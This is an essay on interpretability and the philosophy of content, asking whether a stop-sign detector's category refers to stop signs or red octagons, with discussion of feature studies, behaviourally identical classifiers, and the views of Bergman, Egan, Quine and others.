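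A detector might have no stop-sign unit in its middle layers, only a pattern spread across many units. Such a pattern is harder to find than a single unit, but the stop-sign score at the output is still a single number because engineers designed it that way.

Even a clear effect on the output doesn't establish what a feature represents. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examined models that choose a car's path directly from camera pictures. In one of them, a feature that responded to a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often meant a junction or a traffic light. It would be odd to conclude that the feature represents traffic lights. Similarly, a feature for red could raise the stop-sign score without representing stop signs.

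They also found that a highly active feature may not favour the model's choice. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was very active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight ahead.

### The units that detect curves

Researchers can make a much better case about what a unit responds to by combining these methods. A 2020 study did this for ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit seemed to respond to curves facing a particular direction.

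The researchers first used a program to generate pictures that would activate the units as strongly as possible. The pictures showed curves, even when the researchers had the program favor variety. One researcher then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit he was studying. Most of the pictures he classified as curves had activated it strongly.

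Many of the pictures that activated this unit most were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The researchers traced activations back to the previous layer to check which part of a picture was responsible. They also rotated pictures and found that as one unit stopped responding, another started. Finally, they drew artificial curves and varied their direction, tightness and colour. The unit's response depended heavily on direction but little on colour.

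The study distinguished several claims that the name "curve detector" can conflate. One is that curves cause the activation, rather than something that usually accompanies them. Another is that the unit responds to many kinds of curves, and a third is that it has no other function. The first claim could be true of a unit even if the others were false.

A similar study of a stop-sign unit could show convincingly that it responds to red octagons. The drawings were such good evidence about curves because a drawn curve is a curve. But a drawn stop sign is a red octagon and not a stop sign, so if the unit responds to the drawing, the experiment doesn't determine whether it is correctly detecting a red octagon or mistakenly detecting a stop sign.

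The researchers had a similar difficulty in the next layer. One unit there looked like another curve detector, but ordinary photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and said that choosing between a shape and an object at this stage was a judgement call.

### Errors in the network and errors in the measurement

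The curve unit activated on some pictures that the researcher had sorted as containing no curve. When the researchers traced these activations, they found that many of the apparent errors were responses to faint curves he had missed.

The measuring tool can also be wrong. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that responds to both stop signs and round red lamps, but the detector's final score for a lamp is only 0.03. There are at least three possible explanations. The autoencoder may have merged two patterns that the network keeps separate, which would be an error in the measuring method. The network may have wrongly represented the lamp as a stop sign in a middle layer and corrected this in later layers. Or the feature may represent something broader, such as red objects at the roadside, in which case there was no error to correct.

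Training several autoencoders with different settings would help test the first explanation. If only one of them merged lamps with stop signs, that autoencoder would probably be at fault. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. A researcher might find a later unit that lowers the score for lamps, but whether that unit is correcting a mistake or just adding information depends on what the feature represented.

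Small inaccuracies in these tools can matter. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a layer's activations in a driving model with an autoencoder's reconstruction. A version with 256 features preserved 99.5% of the variation, and one with 1,024 features preserved 99.2%. Yet the model drove worse with the 256-feature version, scoring 0.50 on a standard measure compared with 0.55. The 0.5% of the variation lost by the 256-feature version evidently included information that mattered for driving.

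### Two detectors that agree on every picture

Interpretability is most useful when the outputs don't help. AI safety researchers have studied a general version of this problem, which they call discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers give the same answers on every available example, but one does the intended task and the other does a related task. The aim is to tell which is which from their internal workings.

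Imagine two very simple detectors. Each has internal units for red (*r*), octagonal (*o*) and the word STOP (*w*), with an activation of 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. They compute their raw numbers differently:

colour-and-shape detector: *z* = 6*r* + 6*o* − 9

letter-reading detector: *z* = 12*w* − 9

In the available pictures, every region has either all three features or none of them. Both detectors then have a *z* of 3 for a stop sign and −9 for anything else, so their scores always agree. The table shows what happens when an engineer sets one unit to 0, and how the detectors would respond to some of the other test objects.

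| Test | Colour-and-shape detector | Letter-reading detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary stop sign, "red" unit off | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary stop sign, "STOP" unit off | 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| Restaurant's octagonal board | 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| Blue octagonal STOP sign | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Stop sign printed on clothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The engineer can tell the detectors apart using only an ordinary stop sign, by switching off one unit at a time. The engineer can also predict that the first detector will fire at the restaurant's board and the second won't, before anyone has photographed such a board.

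The units in this example come with names. In a real network, the engineer would have to work out that one unit means "red" and another "octagonal", although both are active for exactly the same signs. Unlabelled pictures of fire engines and tomatoes would help identify the "red" unit. Even without them, the engineer could trace the weights back to the camera's red values, or check whether a unit is active on the face of the sign, along its edge or over the letters.

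Researchers tried this on a small language model that they had trained to classify biographies as those of professors or nurses, using examples in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. Without using the balanced set, the researchers identified the 67 features that contributed most to the answers and judged that 55 of them concerned gender. After they switched off those 55, the model identified the profession correctly 89% of the time, and retraining its final layer raised this to 93%.

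A critic suggested that the researchers could interpret the features only because they had also seen how the features responded to general text, which includes male nurses and female professors. One of the researchers replied that the biographies alone would probably have been enough. With only the biographies, they couldn't strictly have ruled out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought this would be a strange thing for a model to learn. An engineer makes a similar judgement when dismissing the possibility that a "red" unit means "red, but only on stop signs".

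The method worked because gender and profession are easy to tell apart once someone looks at the features. The same researcher expected it to fail for harder pairs, such as "true" and "what smart humans believe to be true". "Stop sign" and "what annotators would label a stop sign" are a similar pair, and a detector that sees only pixels may have no internal features that distinguish them.

Someone also has to specify the intended task, since the town that lists stop signs would prefer the letter-reading detector and the graphic designer would prefer the other one. The internal workings show which detector suits each job, but whether they also show what the categories refer to depends on the theory of content. On Neander's approach, which ties content to the features a system has the function of responding to, the letter-reading detector's category would refer to boards with the word STOP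 and the other detector's to red octagons. If the annotators' intention determines content, both categories refer to stop signs, and the detectors differ only in how they recognise them.

### Recognising a stop sign and referring to one

People also recognise stop signs by their colour, shape and lettering. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) presents a test for models that reason about pictures. One question is whether a stop sign is facing the viewer. In the reference answer, the conclusion that there is a stop sign rests entirely on how the sign looks and where it is: it is red and octagonal, stands on a pole near the kerb, and has white letter shapes that fit the word STOP.

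Finding "red" and "octagonal" units inside a detector isn't enough to show that its category refers to red octagons. If neuroscientists discovered that a driver recognises stop signs entirely by colour and shape, they would have learned how the driver recognises them, but they wouldn't conclude that the driver has only ever thought about red octagons.

However, a driver's idea of a stop sign includes more than the means of recognising one. A driver can think "that is a red octagon, but it isn't a stop sign", and will stop calling the restaurant's board a stop sign after learning what it is. The colour-and-shape detector can't do anything like this, because its only state for stop signs is the one that its "red" and "octagonal" units produce. If its category refers to stop signs, the reason must lie in its training, its labels or its use.

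A more complicated network might contain a reason to prefer one reading. Suppose researchers found one state that occurs for every red octagon and another that also depends on a pole, a junction and a line across the road. The second state is inactive for the restaurant's board and the sign in the truck but active for Japan's triangular stop sign. "Red octagon" would describe that state poorly, and researchers could defend this conclusion without asking what the makers intended. They would still need to test the network on these objects, because a map of its connections wouldn't be convincing if the state didn't respond this way.

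### Do early layers represent colours and the output stop signs?

An attractive compromise is that each reading is right about a different part of the network. Early units would represent colours and edges, middle units shapes such as octagons, and the output stop signs. Räz calls the general idea of such layering a "well-known story" about how image classifiers work.

There is good evidence that early layers respond more to simple features such as colour, and later layers more to objects. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, Zhou and colleagues found 57 units in the first layer that people could interpret. Of these, 36 matched colours and only 2 matched objects. In the fifth layer, 12 of the 194 interpretable units matched colours and 114 matched objects. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in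 newer networks tested on icons. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire came before features for abstract ideas such as "angry".

But these findings don't establish that the output represents stop signs. The obvious name for a unit that combines two visible properties, "red" and "octagonal", is "red octagon". Its position at the end of the network doesn't add any information about traffic law. Researchers who name a late unit after an object face the same kind of choice that arose for network dissection, between "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines".

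A late feature that groups things that look different would be better evidence. Stevens and colleagues found one in CLIP, the model that learned from pictures with captions. The feature responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature they could find in DINOv2 didn't respond reliably to all of these, and the researchers suggest that captions taught CLIP to group them. A comparable stop-sign feature would respond to the American octagon, the Japanese triangle and the Vienna Convention's circular design, but not to the restaurant's board. "Red octagon" would be the wrong name for it. "Looks like a stop sign" might still be right, since a feature that responds to a cartoon of a crash may also respond to a stop sign printed on clothing.

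Lettering complicates the idea that the network builds up from colours to objects along a single route. Ding and colleagues found that the network processed pictures containing written words by a different route from pictures without them. A stop-sign detector might similarly have one route that starts from colour and shape and another that starts from the letters. If either were enough to make it fire, it would respond both to red octagons and to boards that say STOP. A supporter of the layered answer could say that these are two ways of recognising a stop sign, but the wiring also fits the description "red octagon or board with the word STOP", which is the disjunction problem again.

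## Must there be one right answer?

The search for the one thing the detector's category refers to may keep failing because there is no such thing. When a small network's inputs for "red" and "octagonal" always matched, training did not favour either, and Artiga looked for a rule that would select one anyway. Other philosophers would not look for such a rule. The detector's state might have several contents, or its content might depend on what somebody is trying to explain. It might also have a content that people have no word for, or no content except what people attribute to it.

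### Several contents at once

Karl Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, returns to the frog that snaps at pellets. The frog responds to small, dark, moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. Each step helps explain why earlier frogs survived. Neander and Millikan pick different steps as the content of the frog's signal. Bergman sees nothing that makes only one choice right, and he suggests that the signal has all of these contents.

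His main evidence is that theorists can't agree on which answer a good theory should give for the frog, although nobody thinks its signal means "pellet". They want content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours "food", but they also want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing".

The philosopher Manolo Martínez has described this conflict in terms of probability and value, and the detector's month of driving illustrates both. Of its 108 firings, 105 were at red octagons and 100 at stop signs, 80 of which applied to the car. If a firing means "red octagon", 97% of the firings were true, compared with 93% if it means "stop sign". But a true firing is slightly more valuable to the car if it means "stop sign", because the car had to stop in 80 of those 100 cases (80%), compared with 80 of 105 (76%) for "red octagon".

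If the category has both contents, the 100 firings at stop signs were correct on both, the five at advertisements were correct on one, and the three at lamps were correct on neither. We can therefore accept this kind of indeterminacy and still count some firings as errors. This indeterminacy differs from Kripke's problem, in which past use puts no limit on what a word means.

In 2021 Bergman defended the idea by comparing it with vagueness. The word "tall" has no exact cut-off, but people still communicate well with it. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), he withdraws the comparison. A vague word has no sharp boundary even between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making it precise, whereas a list of contents either includes a given content or doesn't. Whether a faded, pinkish octagon still counts as a red octagon is a vague matter. The restaurant's board is a hard case for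 some other reason, since it is clearly a red octagon and clearly not a stop sign.

Bergman proposes to judge indeterminate theories by the same two tests as any others, rather than relying on vagueness. A theory is theoretically adequate if the contents it assigns allow for error, make sense of behaviour and show what a state indicates. It is extensionally adequate if it accounts for the contents that people attribute. He thinks that a set of contents can meet the first test better than a single content. For example, a stop sign ahead makes better sense of braking, but the detector's firing is a more reliable sign of a red octagon. A set of contents could also explain why observers disagree, since each may have correctly identified a different content in the set.

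Truth is harder to accommodate because philosophers usually treat it as all or nothing. If a correct state is simply a true one, the firing at the restaurant's board can't be correct in one respect and mistaken in another. Bergman replies that correctness and truth may be different, though he admits that he would then have to explain how people manage to call sentences true. His reply is fairly plausible for a detector, because the printed caption "stop sign 0.92" can be false of the board even if the score behind it is correct in one respect.

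Another difficulty is that Bergman's theory counts the image on the frog's retina among the contents, because that image also helps to explain the frog's success. Most theorists find this highly implausible, and Bergman has no settled answer. For the same reason, the detector's contents would include a pattern of light at the camera. Stranger candidates, such as "stop sign until the end of next year and letterbox afterwards", fit the detector's past equally well. Bergman excludes these by assuming that some resemblances are natural and others artificial, a distinction he thinks philosophers need for other purposes.

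Bergman doesn't think every representation is indeterminate. Suppose a frog could learn to ignore small, dark things that follow the pop of a BB gun. If its signal meant "small, dark, moving thing", this learning would make the frog worse at representing its surroundings but better at feeding itself. He thinks it more natural to say the signal was about flies or food all along. Human beliefs draw on many kinds of evidence and serve many purposes, and he thinks this narrows each belief to one content.

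A frozen detector learns nothing and computes its score the same way every time, so by this reasoning what its category refers to may well be indeterminate. If the car combined the score with a map and the behaviour of other drivers, and learned from the results, a state later in the car's processing might have more definite content.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Some choices between contents make no difference to which of the detector's firings are errors. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. He points out, in a passage quoted in *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, that the word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. The speaker would agree to "gavagai" in the same situations whichever of these it applied to.

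A working linguist will write down "rabbit". According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine thought this choice has no objective basis and follows a practical maxim that a short expression probably refers to a lasting object that moves as a whole. Williams (2008) explains in *Gavagai again* that, on Quine's view, the choice between rival translations hardly affects which sentences count as true. Critics, including Fodor, have proposed counterexamples.

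The detector's category might refer to stop signs or to the front faces of stop signs. Every stop sign has a front face, so the two readings agree on every firing and every miss, and an engineer can safely ignore the choice between them. This holds only if the face doesn't have to be visible. If the category referred to faces turned towards the camera, a low score for a sign seen from behind would be correct, whereas on the "stop sign" reading it would be a miss. The category might also refer to brief stages of signs, where a stage is a sign during one short stretch of time. That reading makes no difference for a detector that processes one picture at a time, but it would matter to a town that lists its signs, because a sign filmed for a minute is one sign but many stages.

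The choice between "stop sign" and "red octagon" does matter, because it determines whether the five firings at advertisements were mistakes. Philosophers sometimes group choices that matter in this way with choices that don't. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, lists things that the frog's signal might mean, including fly, food, fly or pellet, small dark moving thing, fly stage and undetached fly part. A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken if its signal means "fly", "fly stage" or "undetached fly part", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

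### Content chosen for a purpose

Egan calls the search for the single correct item on that list "something of a fool's errand". She distinguishes two ways of describing a system that computes, one of which gives the mathematical function it computes. A stop-sign detector's function might turn 1,228,800 pixel values into a score, and the detector would compute the same function in a country with no stop signs.

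The other description connects the calculation to the ability someone wants to explain, such as finding stop signs. Egan calls this an intentional gloss, "intentional" meaning that it treats the system's states as being about something. In her view, contents such as "stop sign" belong to the gloss, not to the theory of how the system works. A state can misrepresent, but only relative to a particular task.

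She illustrates this with a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. An identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. That description would be no less scientific, but in Egan's story the book sells badly on Earth. Its readers there wanted to know how they see the things around them, so "edge" is the better gloss for them.

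The same applies to the frog. In a comment below the precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says that a researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

Suppose a car brakes for the restaurant's red octagonal board and is hit by another car. An engineer wants to know why the network gave the board a score of 0.92, and writes that it correctly represented a red octagon. An accident investigator wants to know why the car stopped on an open road, and writes that the detector misrepresented the board as a stop sign. On Egan's view both can be right. They agree about the pixels, the weights and the score, and each chooses the content that helps answer their own question. They would contradict each other only if both claimed to have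 found what the network's state represents regardless of anyone's purpose. A court assigning blame would also need to know what the maker had promised, which is not part of either description.

In the book review *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) objects that our failure to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions are also better than others. A barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. Likewise, an investigator who wrote that the detector had represented a giraffe would be wrong, not just unhelpful.

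Egan can accept part of this. Her account includes facts about what a state correlates with in its normal surroundings, and the detector's score doesn't correlate with giraffes. But it correlates with both stop signs and red octagons, so these facts don't determine which of the two the category refers to. The barometer example doesn't settle this either, since the instrument is an altimeter largely because somebody uses it as one.

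In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue against separating theory from gloss and say that neuroscientists can't identify a vehicle first and then add its content as commentary. Researchers look for brain signals that correlate with something the signals might represent, and as they revise their view of the content, they may also revise their view of which signals carry it.

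This objection is weak for the stop-sign score, which engineers designed as an output and can identify directly. It is stronger for features inside the network, since researchers often find these by looking for whatever responds to pictures of stop signs. Egan answered a similar complaint by saying that researchers can test hypotheses about what a state tracks without assuming an interpretation of it. That seems right for a single test, but it is less clear that researchers could decide which states to test without some idea of what those states might represent.

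### A content without a human name

Both the engineer and the investigator used ordinary English. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses. They imagine a program that searches for the reason people in a community are dying younger. It points to several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The program may have found a real cause that fits none of our categories. People might then look for a similar idea of their own, or try to learn the new category from examples.

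Coelho Mollo and Millière take the same possibility seriously in a 2026 blog post about language models. A model's training history and criteria for success are very unlike a person's, so a model may track features of the world that help it predict text or earn rewards but don't match human concepts, even though people wrote the text it learned from.

Sato and colleagues suspected that stop-sign detectors fired at their oddest pictures because of subtle features that people don't notice. If those features form a real pattern, the category may refer to that pattern. But one could defend any odd set of triggers in this way.

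Cappelen and Dever illustrate a similar danger with the example of someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When told that the rock has no beliefs and belongs to no community of speakers, the owner replies that rocks get their meaning differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer that not just any feature can give a thing content, and that an unfamiliar source of content has to account for how we use content, such as to explain action.

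More specifically, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good account of content in neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the states that carry the content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. We can use these requirements to tell an alien content from a list of things that trigger the detector.

Suppose researchers study the odd pictures until they can sort new ones by eye, even though they can't describe the difference. If their sorting predicts the detector's response to 95% of pictures that neither they nor the detector has seen before, they have probably found a real pattern. The other 5% might be the detector's errors, whereas on the trigger reading no firing could be an error. Or the researchers might have learned slightly the wrong pattern. To justify calling the mismatches errors,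 they would need to show that responding to this pattern explains why the network did well in training or why it is useful now. They would also need to find the internal state that tracks the pattern and show that changing that state changes the detector's score as expected.

A new word for the pattern wouldn't be enough. Cappelen and Dever discuss the invented word "gloobish", which means "having whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Someone could use this word correctly without learning anything more about the feature.

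They don't expect image classifiers that detect stop signs in scenes to be very strange, and call them "fundamentally different, but not alien". People built these systems to make a distinction that people already make. Even if a detector relies on a pattern that nobody can describe, the pattern may only be its way of recognising stop signs. The case for an alien content would be stronger if the network had learned without human labels.

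### Meaning on loan

A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed to use it that way. Philosophers call such meaning derived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories assume that thoughts have underived meaning, since a person could think about how to cross an intersection before any society had agreed on signs for it. The detector's score might have only derived meaning, like the signs it detects.

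A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post argues that meaning enters a network from outside, through the people who produce its training data, set its targets and interpret its outputs. The reader adds that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that making the causes more complicated changes nothing in principle.

The comparison is helpful because thermometers can be wrong. Suppose one hangs on a sunny wall and reads 30 °C when the air is at 20 °C. The liquid has expanded as physics predicts, but the reading is an error because somebody hung the thermometer there to measure the air. It might have been correct if they had wanted the temperature of the wall. In the same way, the detector's firing at the restaurant's board can be a mistake even if the network has no content of its own. But derived meaning doesn't guarantee a single answer because,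 as with deployment functions, the people who supply the meaning may want different things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some trained language models have meaning of their own. On their account, a state has meaning only if it carries information about something in the world and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. A thermometer's liquid carries information about temperature, but its tendency to expand didn't come from learning. The thermometer may be too simple a comparison for a detector, whose weights came from training.

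Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, wondered why this should matter. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady temperature, until they work well. In both cases, people judge the success.

However, a human judge doesn't always make the resulting content derived. A trainer chooses to reward a sniffer dog with a treat for finding explosives but not sausages, yet the dog's recognition of the smell still seems to be its own. Unlike a detector, the dog wants the treat and had perceived smells before its training, so a defender of the borrowed view can accept the example and still deny that the detector's score has underived content.

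Egan questions the contrast between machines and brains by looking at theories of human vision. A state with underived content should have one definite content, but she finds that the states in computational theories of human vision have definite contents only when the theorist's purposes help to fix them. If she is right, the detector's lack of a single content doesn't distinguish it from the early stages of human vision.

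### A car stops for a jacket

A stop sign printed on a pedestrian's jacket could plausibly cause a false alarm that makes a car brake sharply on a clear road. The detector that Riya and colleagues tested responded to signs on clothing with very high confidence.

Bergman could say that the firing on the jacket was correct about a red octagon and mistaken about a stop sign. On Egan's view, an investigator could call it a mistake while an engineer studying how the network responds to shapes called it accurate. If the category has an alien content, we can't tell whether the firing was a mistake until we know whether the jacket fits the pattern. If the category's meaning comes from the carmaker, the firing was a mistake, but a clothing company using the same network to find such jackets could count it as a success.

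The car was wrong to stop in any case, because its job is to stop where the law or safety requires. Engineers could reduce the problem by adding many pictures of such jackets, labeled 0, to the training set. On Bergman's view, this could change what the category refers to, because "red octagon" alone would no longer explain the network's success in training. If the meaning is on loan, the category refers to stop signs before and after the retraining, and the detector has only become better at finding them.
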